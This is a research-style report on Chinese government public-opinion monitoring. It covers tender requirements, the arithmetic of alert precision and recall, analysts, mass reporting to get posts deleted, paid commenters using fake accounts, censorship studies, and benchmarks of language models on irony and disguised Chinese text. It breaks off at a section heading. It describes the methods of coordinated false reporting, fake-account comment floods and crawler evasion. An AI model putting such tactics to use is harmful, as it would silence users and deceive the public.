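The propaganda department of Liucheng county wanted its system to keep blacklists and whitelists, and to start "emergency warning and handling" within 15 minutes of finding listed material online. The Zherong police allowed three minutes to collect a post. A vendor that took that long would have 12 minutes left under Liucheng's deadline for everything else, including any check by a person.

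Several buyers also want a severity scale. A 2014 article in the journal Xuexi proposed four classes of public opinion incident, and the Beijing traffic police wanted the system to give each day a "public opinion level". Such grades help an office decide whom to notify, but people choose the cut-offs between them, just as they choose a classifier's threshold.

### Checking by people

In most of the detailed tenders, analysts review the software's output before it reaches the client. The Beijing traffic police wanted analysts to sort and screen the material, check it by hand and report the important items in real time. The police expected 10 to 15 "sensitive public opinion bulletins" on an average day, a tiny fraction of what the software would flag.

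The station committee asked for a team of at least 10 for 2025, all with the title of online public opinion analyst, and at least 15 for 2026. The increase may be due to the two airports, which were not in the earlier requirement. In both years, the team had to include a patrol group of at least two people who looked through the internet for relevant posts, which gives the committee a chance of finding what its 3,000 keywords miss. According to the 2025 document, the committee was buying the service partly so that technical problems would not keep it from discovering an incident until the incident had grown.

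Companies that censor their own platforms also still rely on people. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found in *The party's AI* that AI now does much of this censorship. But they concluded from more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers that the companies still need people for the cultural and political judgement that the software lacks. They expect this dependence to shrink.

Suppose an analyst sees the traveller's post at 8.20 and decides to wait. The analyst then sends a warning at 8.45, after the blogger shares the post. The station committee wants warnings in a group chat on Jingban, the Beijing government's office app, with a phone call or text message if necessary. The software can also send alerts automatically by WeChat, text message and email at any hour. For a sudden incident, the vendor must deliver a rapid report within 30 to 60 minutes, so the committee could have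 one by 9.45. The daily report is due by 5 p.m., so the taxi queue would appear in the next day's report, and perhaps again in the monthly, half-yearly and annual reports.

### How many of the alerts are right?

Each post a system checks has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a post that matters and that the system flags, and a false positive is a post that doesn't matter but that the system flags. A false negative is a post that matters but that the system misses, and a true negative is a post that doesn't matter and that the system doesn't flag.

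precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

false positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

Precision is the share of alerts that flag important posts, and recall is the share of important posts that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags. When important posts are rare, a system can have a very low false positive rate and still have low precision.

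Suppose, using invented numbers, that the keyword rules leave 200,000 posts a day for the classifier, and 40 of them matter to the client. With a recall of 90 per cent, the classifier finds 36 of the 40. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it also flags about 2,000 of the other 199,960. The client's analysts get about 2,036 alerts, of which 36 are worth reading, so the precision is 1.8 per cent. If the vendor cuts the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent and recall stays the same, about 200 false alerts remain and the precision rises to about 15 per cent. The table also shows how long analysts need to check the alerts at 30 seconds each, and includes a system that never flags anything.

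| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| False alerts | about 2,000 | about 200 | 0 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 15% | none to measure |
| Checking time per day | 17 hours | 2 hours | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.98% |

A system with a precision of 1.8 per cent may still be worth buying because it leaves far fewer posts to read. Reading all 200,000 posts at the same speed would take 1,667 hours a day, or more than 200 people on eight-hour shifts. The weaker of the two classifiers reduces that to 17 hours. An office that keeps three analysts on duty around the clock, as the Beijing traffic police wanted to, has 72 hours of labour a day, which is more than enough to check 2,000 false alerts. Cheap labour makes a mediocre classifier usable, and this is probably one reason why so many tenders cover both software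 and shift workers.

A classifier with a 1 per cent false positive rate, applied to all 150 million items a day, would produce 1.5 million false alerts and 12,500 hours of checking each day. The vendor therefore has to discard most of the material with keyword rules first, and any important posts the rules discard by mistake never reach the classifier. If the rules let through 80 per cent of the important posts and the classifier catches 90 per cent of those, the two together catch 72 per cent.

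### What does "accuracy" in a tender mean?

In statistics, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right:

accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / all posts

In the invented example, the system that flags nothing is right about 199,960 posts and wrong about 40, an accuracy of 99.98 per cent. Both of the useful classifiers have lower accuracy. Accuracy is a poor guide whenever the posts being sought are rare, because it depends almost entirely on how the system classifies the harmless ones.

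The Shijingshan propaganda department demanded that early warnings be at least 80 per cent accurate, which could mean different things. If it meant that the system should judge at least 80 per cent of all posts correctly, a system that never warned anybody would pass, because few posts need a warning. If it meant that at least 80 per cent of important posts should trigger a warning, a system that flagged every post would pass.

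The most natural reading is that four warnings in five should be justified, which is a demand for precision. In the invented example, 36 true alerts could then come with at most 9 false ones, so the classifier could flag no more than one harmless post in about 22,000. That is very hard for software alone. But the vendor could meet the target with the weaker classifier if analysts checked its alerts first and removed all but a few of the 2,000 or so false ones. An 80 per cent figure for the warnings that reach the client may therefore mostly reflect the analysts' work rather than the classifier's accuracy.

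Officials should care most about recall, but they can hardly check it. In the example, the classifier with the 1 per cent false positive rate leaves nearly 198,000 posts unflagged, four of them important. An official who read a random sample of 1,000 unflagged posts would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding any of the four. The client usually learns of a miss after the incident has spread.

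A better test compares the results of two vendors. Suppose one finds 36 important posts, another finds 30, and 27 appear on both lists. If the two miss posts independently, the total number of important posts is about 36 × 30 / 27 = 40. Vendors who crawl the same platforms with similar keywords tend to miss the same posts, so the true total is probably higher. Beijing, with its 40 or so separate monitoring systems, would be a good place to try this if the offices shared their data.

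Buyers often count documents instead of measuring accuracy, so a vendor could miss half of the posts that mattered and still be paid in full if it delivered the reports. The station committee's requirement for 2026 contains no accuracy figure, but it specifies 365 daily reports, 12 monthly reports and at least 15 rapid reports. The Shenzhen bureau will accept the year's work if the vendor delivers, among other things, a working system, its records, 250 daily reports, 12 monthly reports and at least three training sessions. The bureau scores bidders out of 100, with up to 20 points for the qualifications of the vendor's staff and up to 10 for the vendor's own software and intellectual property certificates, but no points depend on a test of whether the software finds the right posts.

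### What the system cannot collect

All of these measures apply only to posts the vendor has collected, and it can't collect a large part of online conversation. The WeChat sources the station committee lists are public accounts, which anyone can read. If the traveller had complained in a family group chat, a crawler would have had no page to visit. Tencent, the company that runs WeChat, can scan such messages, and the police can demand them from it, but a vendor working for a railway station committee normally can't do either. Someone could join a large group and copy what people write there, but this works for one group at a time and doesn't produce 150 million items a day.

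Platforms also defend their public pages by limiting how many pages one address can load, requiring visitors to log in, and blocking behaviour that looks automated. Vendors can spread their requests over many internet addresses to get around these defences. The traditional medicine institute asked for a pool of addresses that could "simulate real machines and different user attributes", such as region, interests and age. Its stated reason was that many sites show different content to different visitors, so a crawler that always looks like the same person collects a skewed sample. Simulating different users also makes a crawler harder to block.

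Ryan and colleagues describe platform software that finds and deletes banned material within seconds. A vendor's crawler that checks the platform every minute will often miss these posts, so the client's data may lack the most sensitive material.

Foreign platforms also pose a legal problem, because China blocks many of them. Several buyers forbade vendors to collect foreign data by "jumping over the wall", the usual phrase for evading the block. The Tibetan court and the Shijingshan propaganda department required vendors to have their own technical facilities abroad, and the Gansu government wanted a dedicated line to carry the data back to China. Small vendors are unlikely to have foreign facilities or a dedicated line.

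A public report on the Black Lives Matter protests, produced in June 2020 by the listed vendor TRS, shows how this can affect the data. The Jamestown Foundation found that 62 per cent of the 23.5 million messages and articles TRS analysed came from Weibo or WeChat. Twitter supplied 0.03 per cent (roughly 7,000 items) and Facebook 0.02 per cent (roughly 4,700), even though the protests were widely discussed in the United States. TRS may collect more for paying clients than it shows in its free reports.

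## What do officials do with an alert?

Suppose the station committee in Beijing has received its warning about the taxi queue. It could ask the police to move the touts on, publish a reply, try to get the post removed, or have people post more cheerful comments around it. Procurement notices use the word *chuzhi*, or "handling", for all of these. Perry Link told ChinaFile that it means putting something in the place where it ought to be. Most notices don't specify a method. The police in Beijing's Tongzhou district, for example, asked for public opinion to be "speedily handled". Only a few notices mention deletion.

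### Who can delete a post?

An office that can't delete posts itself has to ask one that can. In 2017 the State Taxation Administration told bidders that, in a wave of bad publicity, the vendor would collect the sources and links. The administration would then ask the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body above the national internet regulator, to "assist with post deletion".

Offices in the propaganda system are better placed to remove content. The Sichuan branch of the national computer emergency team wanted to block or delete information with "one click". The propaganda department of Liucheng county wanted software that let its staff submit "blocking tasks". ChinaFile takes this to mean that both offices had the authority to delete content. The county's wording is ambiguous, because staff who submit a task may be sending a request to someone with more power.

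A city cyberspace office can penalize local websites and tell them how to display news. ProPublica's *Leaked Documents Show How China's Army of Paid Internet Trolls Helped Censor* (2020), a joint investigation with the New York Times, draws on more than 3,200 directives and 1,800 other files from cyberspace offices in the eastern city of Hangzhou. A hacker group supplied the files, and the reporters verified many of them. Hangzhou's office gave each local website 100 points at the start of a quarter and deducted points for failing to police posts. In early 2020 two sites lost ten points each for "publishing illegal information related to the epidemic". The office also told news sites which links to put on their home screens, for how many hours, and which headlines to set in bold.

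### Seven people and sixty platforms

The lowest-level offices have much less influence, especially over the big national platforms. For *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?* (2024), the sociologists Zhang, Xu and Liu spent three months in the summer of 2022 in the cyberspace office of a place they call District T, in a prosperous eastern city, and interviewed 42 current and former staff. The district has more than half a million residents and several universities, but its cyberspace office had seven employees to watch more than 60 platforms.

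The office formally answers to both the cyberspace office above it and the district's Party committee. It works mainly for local leaders because the committee's publicity department controls its budget, staffing and promotions.

District T bought a subscription to Public Opinion Assistant, an online service that sells county, prefecture and province packages, which differ in keyword list size, number of devices and hours of training. The district's staff maintain their own keyword list, which includes the names of local leaders, universities and landmarks, along with the nicknames and sound-alike spellings that people use to avoid censorship. Each morning they open the program, read the posts it has highlighted and forward the links they want removed. The program also generates daily, weekly and monthly reports in the style of official documents, almost ready to send to superiors.

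Staff valued the service partly because it saved them embarrassment. For them, the worst outcome was a superior finding a post they had missed.

But getting a post removed was harder than finding it. "We cannot compel media companies to remove negative information directly," the director told the researchers. Much of the director's work was visiting provincial officials and platform managers to build connections for a real emergency. The office could not use up those connections on hundreds of small requests a day. Its superiors would not have supported such requests, because most of the posts threatened only the district's reputation. The police, the publicity departments and the platforms usually removed the most sensitive posts before District T could react, so the office was left with complaints about local matters and things like funny clips of a teenager smoking at school.

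### Mass reporting

Every Chinese platform must offer its users a "Report" button, and District T's staff used it from their own phones, as if they were ordinary members of the public. This worked badly at first. Platforms depend on users' posts and don't like to delete them without a reason, and they give less weight to reports from accounts that report too often. Opening new accounts didn't help, because a platform can tell when several accounts share a phone. The staff were delighted when the researchers arrived, because they wanted the researchers' social media accounts, which had no history of excessive reporting.

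The office's solution was a WeChat group of nearly 100 people, nicknamed the Cavalry Team, who all reported the same post, ideally within five to ten minutes of its appearance. Many platforms' algorithms treat a burst of complaints as a sign of trouble. One officer said that members could tick any reason, because the platform would skip its review if it received enough complaints. The officer added that long complaints worked better than short ones. Members also asked friends and relatives to join in.

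According to one of the office's own weekly summaries, the team targeted 301 posts and the platforms removed 286 of them, or 95 per cent. Zhang and colleagues say that such rates were typical. Some of the posts might have disappeared anyway, but the staff had seen their individual reports fail, so mass reporting probably made a large difference.

Campaigns like this are hard to spot because Chinese platforms receive so many reports. Miao's *Managing Digital Contention in China* cites official figures of 5.7 million illegal posts reported in February 2018 alone. Weibo had also recruited "community supervisors", who got 200 yuan a month towards their broadband bills and a chance to win an iPhone if they filed at least 200 reports a month. That February, the 20 most active supervisors averaged 67,000 reports each, or one every 12 seconds for eight hours every day, so some of them were probably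 using software.

Mass reporting fails once a story has spread. A scandal at a hospital in District T produced 5,226 critical messages within 24 hours. More than 120 influential accounts shared it, and over 20 newspapers covered it. An officer said the office could do nothing by then, so it preferred to silence a story before anyone noticed it. This helps explain why buyers ask for alerts within minutes.

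### Borrowed staff

Most of the Cavalry Team did not work for the cyberspace office. The state limits how many people each office may employ, so the office asked the district's Party leaders to lend it young civil servants from subdistrict offices and other agencies. They kept their own jobs, got no extra pay and stayed on call in the evenings and at weekends. An unencrypted spreadsheet of their account names and passwords circulated in the chat group, so that colleagues could use the accounts to report posts when the owners were off duty.

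Borrowed staff also brought useful contacts. If people kept complaining about a polluted river or noise at night, the office could work through a colleague from another department to get the problem fixed. It could also try to persuade the people complaining to keep quiet. Zhang and colleagues mention both responses but do not say which was more common.

Posts about local leaders took priority. When people online mocked the new city mayor's taste in clothes, the city's publicity chief phoned District T's director, who apologised and told the staff to put everything else aside and count the posts by platform and type within half an hour. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fear of missing something dangerous leads offices to delete large numbers of harmless posts, and that this work took up most of the staff's time. They studied only one office but expect most mid-sized counties and cities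 to work in much the same way.

### Online commenters

Officials who can't remove a post can bury it under others. In a 2019 notice, the Beijing High People's Court sought a vendor to supply 10,000 fake Weibo accounts and 20,000 on other sites, which it called "vests", for commenters employed by the court. The accounts had to appear to come from 40 cities and be able to post from 70,000 internet addresses. The system had to publish 5,000 posts an hour and let at least 700 people work at the same time. With 700 commenters, that comes to about 43 accounts and seven posts an hour each, which people could manage by hand.

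The court also wanted software to score the commenters. A comment with recycled content or with three characters or fewer would earn nothing, and a comment would earn fewer points the longer its author took to respond to an assignment. A comment that an administrator saved would earn three points. A comment with words hinting at organised commenting would lose six points, and the system would not publish it, presumably to catch people who pasted in their instructions by mistake. None of the criteria that ChinaFile lists measures whether readers believed a comment.

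Rachel Stern, a legal scholar at Berkeley who studies Chinese courts' purchases, called the scale unusual. We don't know whether the court got its 30,000 accounts.

In a 2017 notice, the traffic police in Lanzhou planned to automate part of the work by using a "smart commenting system" from the vendor Eefung alongside human commenters from the city's internet news centre. The software would identify negative posts, then use automatic replies and upvotes to "dilute, bury, and suppress" them. On a site that puts the most-liked comments first, upvoting harmless comments pushes a complaint down to where few people will read it. Jeffrey Knockel of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, pointed out that such software will make mistakes, but that the people affected can hardly tell because their posts are still online.

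Most systems still depend on people. In 2026 Ohlberg described a product called "Army Dog", which administrators use to assign tasks, distribute talking points and time comments, and found countless similar apps. The Hangzhou leak included files and code from Urun, a vendor with at least two dozen contracts with local agencies and state-owned companies since 2016. Urun's app assigns tasks to commenters, who post from their personal accounts and upload a screenshot as proof. The software then calculates their pay. One document lists rates for the southern city of Guangzhou: 25 dollars for an original post of more than 400 characters, 40 cents for flagging a negative comment for deletion and one cent for a repost. Urun also made a training game in which two teams compete to write the more popular posts.

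The Hangzhou directives show how officials combined these methods after the death of the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang. Officials told news sites not to send push notifications about his death and told platforms to remove his name gradually from the lists of trending topics. They ordered commenters to "conceal their identity, avoid crude patriotism and sarcastic praise". They also told local offices to watch for posts with pictures of candles or an entirely black image.

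Afterwards the districts reported success. One said that its workers' comments, which had been read more than 40,000 times, had "effectively eliminated city residents' panic", although the number of reads doesn't show whether anyone calmed down. One county reported that police had investigated 16 people for spreading rumours, warned 14 and detained two. Another district said that it had 1,500 "cybersoldiers" watching closed WeChat groups, which a vendor's crawler cannot read.

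### What do the commenters write?

Paid commenters appear to mostly avoid arguing with the government's critics, although many people assumed otherwise. The best evidence comes from Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in the southern province of Jiangxi. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published two years of email from the district's Internet Propaganda Office. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) uses 43,757 posts extracted from those emails, which commenters had sent in to show that they had done their work.

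Over 99 per cent of the posts came from more than 200 government offices, including the tax and sports bureaus and the district court. The three political scientists found no sign that anyone received 50 cents a post, or any extra pay. Guangzhou's price list suggests that practice varies from place to place.

The researchers sorted a random sample of 200 posts by hand and found none that taunted foreign countries or argued with critics. They then estimated statistically that about 80 per cent of the whole collection was cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and thanks to revolutionary heroes, and that another 14 per cent praised officials or made suggestions without arguing with anyone. Commenters might have reported only their most cheerful work, so the researchers also examined every post from 498 of the commenters' Weibo accounts. Cheerleading made up a smaller share of these posts,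 51 per cent, but argument still made up only 6 per cent.

The posts came in bursts. The largest, of more than 18,000, praised fallen heroes around the Qingming festival, when families tend graves and the authorities fear protests. On the day of deadly riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the propaganda office sent an email about the incident at 5.30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it had told the city about hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream". King and colleagues infer that the aim is to distract people from events that could lead to protest, because arguing would keep the subject alive.

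The timing of some of the bursts supports the idea that the posts were meant to distract. But others coincided with political meetings and a new public holiday, when a propaganda office would want cheerful posts anyway. Cheerful posts are also the safest kind for a tax clerk with a quota to write. King and colleagues think such explanations are less likely because of the timing, but they could not measure whether the posts distracted anybody.

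To see whether Zhanggong was typical, the researchers looked in 100 randomly chosen counties for accounts that had commented on or forwarded the county government's posts and had ten followers or fewer. The content was much the same as in Zhanggong, with 64 per cent cheerleading. They then messaged a sample of the account holders, praising their posts and asking whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance". Of those who answered, 59 per cent said yes, as did 57 per cent of known commenters from Zhanggong, but only 19 per cent of a random sample of other Weibo users. Only 6.5 per cent of those contacted replied, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 59 and 19 is large.

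The study is best known for its estimate that the government fabricates 448 million posts a year. King and colleagues built it up in steps:

1. The emails contained 30,215 posts from one year. The researchers knew of 1,031 accounts in Zhanggong that seemed to exist only for such posts, and 202 of them appeared in the emails. They assumed that the emails covered the same share of the posts as of the accounts, which gives 30,215 × 1,031 / 202, or about 154,000 posts.
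2. Zhanggong had about 290,000 internet users, so this was 0.53 posts per user.
3. Applied to Jiangxi's internet users, the rate gives 10.65 million posts for the province.
4. Dividing this by the number of internet users in Jiangxi gives 0.73 posts per user. Multiplied by China's 618 million users, that makes 448 million.

The rate should not have risen between the second and fourth steps. It rose because the third step uses about 20 million internet users for Jiangxi and the fourth uses 14.7 million. With the same number in both steps, the rate stays at 0.53 and the total is about 328 million.

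A bigger uncertainty is that the estimate is based on one district, whose rich revolutionary history may make its officials unusually keen. We can be fairly confident only that the number of fake posts is very large, probably in the hundreds of millions a year. Even so, they are a small share of all posts. The researchers estimate that about 212 million of the 448 million were on commercial platforms, where people wrote some 80 billion posts a year, so fewer than one post in 300 there was fake. People would hardly notice the fakes if they were spread evenly, which may be another reason for the bursts.

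### Which posts do censors remove?

For an earlier study of deletion, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), the same three researchers, King, Pan and Roberts, collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 sites before censors could remove them, then checked which ones had disappeared. They found that harsh criticism of the government often survived. Censors removed posts about events with "collective action potential", meaning protests, people who had organised protests before, and nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests. Even posts that supported the government disappeared if they were about such an event.

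When police arrested the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011, posts about him surged and so did deletions, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*. Deletions did not rise when posts surged about a rumoured change to the one-child policy.

This method misses posts that fail review before publication, because an outside observer never sees them, and many sites hold some posts for such review. So for *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts of their own between April and July 2013. Native speakers wrote each post separately and modelled it on real ones. In each round, an account submitted one post that supported the government and one that opposed it. Usually one of the two, chosen at random, was about a collective action event, such as a village protest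 over land seized for a golf course, and the other was about an ordinary policy or scandal.

Posts about the collective action events were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than the other posts. Whether a post supported or opposed the government made no detectable difference. Censors also did not single out posts about corruption, demonstrations in Hong Kong or a protest that took place mainly online.

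Two-thirds of the sites used automatic review, which caught 40 per cent of all posts, and 63 per cent of those never appeared. The software was clumsy. It searched for keywords such as "masses", "incident" and "corruption", and because posts praising a new anti-corruption policy used the word "corruption" more than posts attacking it, the software held back more of the praise. Automatic review accounted for almost none of the disappearance of posts about protests. Human censors read those posts afterwards and removed them.

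The researchers also set up a private discussion site in China so they could ask a software company's support staff how to censor it. The company advised two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this, King and colleagues estimated that China's internet companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors, far fewer than the two million people the Beijing News counted as monitoring opinion.

Other scholars have disputed the conclusion that the authorities tolerate criticism. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, argue that the 2013 study overlooked official consultations, in which the government asks the public to comment on a policy. If people were free to criticise a policy because the government had invited them to, that is weak evidence that it tolerates uninvited criticism. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a study of media censorship, notes research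 suggesting that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy, whether or not a protest is likely.

The rules may also have tightened since 2013. In February 2018 the Party announced a plan to abolish China's presidential term limits. According to Miao, Weibo locked out users who spoke against the plan or shared posts about it, and closed the accounts of the fiercest critics. The question-and-answer site Zhihu removed 37,770 politically sensitive posts in a week, 38 per cent more than the week before. No street protest was under way, so the 2013 theory would not predict this censorship.

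District T's work in 2022 fits the theory even less well, since posts about the mayor's clothes were unlikely to cause a riot. The local leaders' own staff got posts deleted by posing as a crowd of offended users. King and colleagues could not have detected this kind of censorship. Their experiment dealt mostly with national news and used new accounts, which presumably had few readers, so no county official had a reason to go after the posts. The platforms' censors also had little reason to care about a county's image.

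## Where does the text analysis go wrong?

In 2013, automatic review on Chinese websites held back praise for an anti-corruption policy because the praise contained the word "corruption". Current language models make far fewer mistakes of this kind, but they still make errors with irony, disguised words, video, breaking news and minority languages. Researchers have measured some of these errors on Chinese text, mostly using insults and hate speech, probably because such posts are easier to collect and publish than political ones. People disguise political complaints with the same tricks, so the results are also relevant to monitoring.

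### Negative sentiment and political risk

Officials who buy monitoring mostly worry about political risk, meaning the chance that a post will lead to a protest, a scandal or the end of someone's career. Many systems give them a sentiment score instead. A sentiment score is reasonable for ranking a county's departments by how the public sees them, as Liucheng did, but political risk depends on facts outside the text, such as who wrote the post, how many people are sharing it and whether an anniversary is near. The jokes about the mayor's clothes that alarmed District T may well have scored as cheerful. Thousands of furious posts about a football match would score as very negative even though they pose no risk to local officials.

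Some evidence supports sentiment scores. *Assessing Post Deletion in Sina Weibo* (2019) used classifiers to sort deleted and surviving posts into 14 categories, and found that sentiment was the only sign of deletion that held across topics. In their 2013 experiment, by contrast, King, Pan and Roberts found no detectable difference in censorship between posts that supported the government and posts that opposed it. Both findings can be right, because an angry post can defend the government. The angry posts in the 2019 data may also have differed from the calm ones in other ways, such as how many people had read them. Keywords alone don't determine whether a post is deleted either. *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship* (2020) compared censored and uncensored Weibo posts that contained the same sensitive words, and found other features of the language that helped predict which ones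 the censors removed.

These studies predict which posts will be deleted, not which posts are risky. A classifier trained on deleted posts will imitate the censors, including offices like District T that delete harmless posts out of fear. Engineers can't easily get better labels. Annotators can vote on whether a sentence is an insult, but nobody can know which deleted posts would have led to a protest. A vendor's claim that its risk grades are accurate is therefore very hard to check, even for the vendor.

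### Irony and quotation

*You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of irony. The researchers collected more than 200,000 records of public exchanges from four Chinese platforms and picked out playful, ironic or coded comments that make sense only in context. From these they built 4,735 multiple-choice questions, each with five possible readings of a comment. Eight language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, drafted the questions, and people checked and corrected them. Each model then answered the questions the other models had drafted.

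The models averaged 68.7 per cent, and the best, a small model called Qwen 3.5 9B, got 81.4 per cent. People who answered a random sample of 300 questions got 90.8 per cent. The ranking of the models probably means little, because scores depended heavily on which model had drafted the question. GPT-5.5, for example, got 96 per cent on Qwen's questions and 31 per cent on Llama 4 Maverick's. The gap between the average model and people is more convincing, though the models date from spring 2026 or earlier and newer ones may have narrowed it.

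DeepSeek misread a comment on the news that a woman with Down syndrome had become a lawyer: "The age of grand correctness. Kardashian will collapse when she sees this news." Human readers took this as a sneer at political correctness, but DeepSeek interpreted it as praise for the woman's ability. GPT-5.5 misread the comment "My Buddha ferries only the wealthy across", posted under an advertisement for an immigration route through religious visas. It interpreted the comment as serious satire, while the human readers saw a mild joke. The first mistake would cause a monitoring system to miss hostility, and the second would cause it to raise a false alarm.

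When Hong and colleagues showed the models a comment without the thread around it, their average score fell to 29.6 per cent, not far above the 20 per cent that guessing would give. This is a problem for vendors because a crawler that searches for keywords may save a comment without its thread. But the researchers deliberately chose comments that depend on context, so the scores don't measure how often a system would misinterpret irony in ordinary use.

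Knowing who wrote a post also helps software detect sarcasm. *A GAN and LLM-Driven Data Augmentation Framework for Dynamic Linguistic Pattern Modeling* (2026) describes a sarcasm detector that uses a person's earlier posts as well as the text and its context. It beat language models that had no such history, although its developers ran the comparison themselves, on a dataset they had partly generated with AI. If the result holds up, vendors have a commercial reason to keep files on individual users, because the files would make their sentiment scores more accurate.

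Quotation tends to cause false alarms, because someone who repeats an insult to report it uses the same words as the person who made it. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts quotations in one harmless category with educational material and replies to abuse, so its results don't show how many errors come from quotation alone.

### Sound-alikes, emoji and altered characters

Many Chinese characters sound alike, so a writer can swap characters and leave the sound of a sentence nearly unchanged. For example, the Chinese for "this building is sheltered from the wind" sounds almost the same as a crude way of saying "this idiot has gone crazy". Readers who sound the sentence out understand the insult, but a keyword rule doesn't detect it.

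Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ToxiCloakCN*, made an early test of this trick. They took 4,582 sentences, half of them offensive, and replaced 30 per cent of the characters with sound-alikes or emoji. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4o, the best model tested, scored 0.796 on the plain sentences, 0.727 with sound-alikes and 0.754 with emoji. Each score is the average of the F1 for offensive sentences and the F1 for harmless ones. One sentence it classified as harmless was made up of a few emoji and the English word "house", which sounds like the Chinese for "a good death". The sentence meant that men who fawn on women don't deserve a good death.

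Xiao and colleagues also tried a fixed list of swear words, and report that its score fell from 0.300 to 0.003. These figures can't be correct averages of the two F1 scores, because a list that flagged nothing would score about 0.33 on this dataset. But we should expect the score to fall when the listed words are no longer in the text.

These disguises were artificial, but Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, collected 500 real posts from RedNote, a popular lifestyle platform, in which users had replaced words with sound-alike characters, letters or digits. Half the posts were offensive. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found 136 of the 250 offensive posts and wrongly flagged 19 harmless ones, an F1 of 0.672. GPT-4o found only 109. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, it found 93 and judged the post about the building and the wind harmless. It found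 125 when they also supplied the text in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. Xiao and colleagues had concluded that pinyin did not help.

Newer models still have trouble with altered characters. A writer can split the character 加 ("add") into its parts, 力 and 口, or type the Japanese letters カ and ロ, which look almost the same. Wang and colleagues altered 980 posts in ways like these and gave both versions to 12 models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. People could recognise 99 per cent of the altered characters even without context. But of the decisions that the models got right on the original text, they got 24.3 per cent wrong on the altered text. They missed more harmful posts (up 6.1 percentage points) and flagged more harmless or unclear ones (up 4.7 points).

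Accuracy fell by only 5.0 points overall, because the alterations also turned some wrong answers into right ones. This suggests many of the decisions were unreliable even before the alterations. Human annotators agreed only modestly on the labels before discussing them, so some of the posts were hard to classify. Warning the models about disguised characters helped by only one or two points.

These three studies differ in the posts and scores they used, so they don't show whether models have improved since 2024. A fair comparison would run old and new models on the same test.

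### New words and commercial services

*New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary words that have acquired an insulting or otherwise harmful meaning, such as "Android" for people of low status (who supposedly can't afford an iPhone) and "country girl" as a slur on feminists. The main test has 624 sentences with new words, and 490 of those sentences are harmful. A second test has 368 sentences without such words. The researchers tested language models and the moderation services that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba sell to websites. They also built their own system, SeTox, a small language model that can look up unfamiliar words in a search engine.

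| | Harmful new words caught | Accuracy on ordinary language |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu moderation | 0.0% | 55.4% |
| Tencent moderation | 16.5% | 72.0% |
| Alibaba comment moderation | 21.2% | 68.5% |
| Alibaba user-content moderation | 26.3% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 55.8% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-Max (2025) | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| SeTox, with search | 92.9% | 93.2% |

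The language models performed similarly on ordinary language, but newer models did much better on new words. Models released since these tests have probably improved further. The moderation services did badly on both tests, but we should discount Baidu's result because a service would get exactly the same result by approving every sentence. Its settings probably covered something other than insults.

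The test may overstate how well the language models perform. Qwen3-Max helped to choose the words and wrote example sentences for them, though people reviewed its work. The list also includes only words whose harmful meaning appeared on the first page of Google results, so it leaves out newly coined words, which a monitoring client would most like to know about.

Two of the researchers work at China's national computer emergency centre, whose Sichuan branch wanted to be able to delete posts with one click. The researchers' categories of harm include politically sensitive topics, so the same method could presumably find political code words.

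Cui and colleagues tested services that screen posts for websites, not the monitoring products that propaganda departments buy. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the alerts or sentiment scores in a Chinese monitoring product. Vendors tend to advertise other things, such as speed. Eefung claims that its reporting tool makes analysts more than ten times as efficient, according to Ryan and colleagues. When the Shijingshan propaganda department demanded warnings that were 80 per cent accurate, outsiders had no way to learn whether any bidder could meet the target with software alone. If a bidder's software did no better than the moderation services in the table, it would have missed about three-quarters of the harmful new words.

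### Pictures, speech and video

Users often post text as screenshots, which keyword rules can't search until software extracts the words. The best current models read clean images fairly well. When Wang and colleagues showed ten models their altered text as images, the models kept about 81 per cent of their correct decisions on characters with foreign look-alikes, compared with 76 per cent for the 12 models that read it as text. On characters split into parts, the result was worse for images, at 78 per cent compared with 84 per cent for text. The researchers used neatly printed text and did not test screenshots, handwriting or blurry pictures.

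Transcribing speech introduces further errors. Suppose software transcribes 95 per cent of characters correctly and its errors are independent. The probability that it transcribes a four-character keyword correctly is then 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, so transcription errors alone would make a keyword rule miss nearly one mention in five. Real errors cluster in noisy recordings, dialects and unusual names, so a system might transcribe a news bulletin perfectly and a shouting match outside a factory very badly.

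None of these studies tested speech or video. Hong and colleagues point out that irony in a video may come from a gesture, the editing or the background music. Some images have no words, like the candles and black squares that officials in Hangzhou told their staff to watch for after Li Wenliang's death.

### Topics that become sensitive overnight

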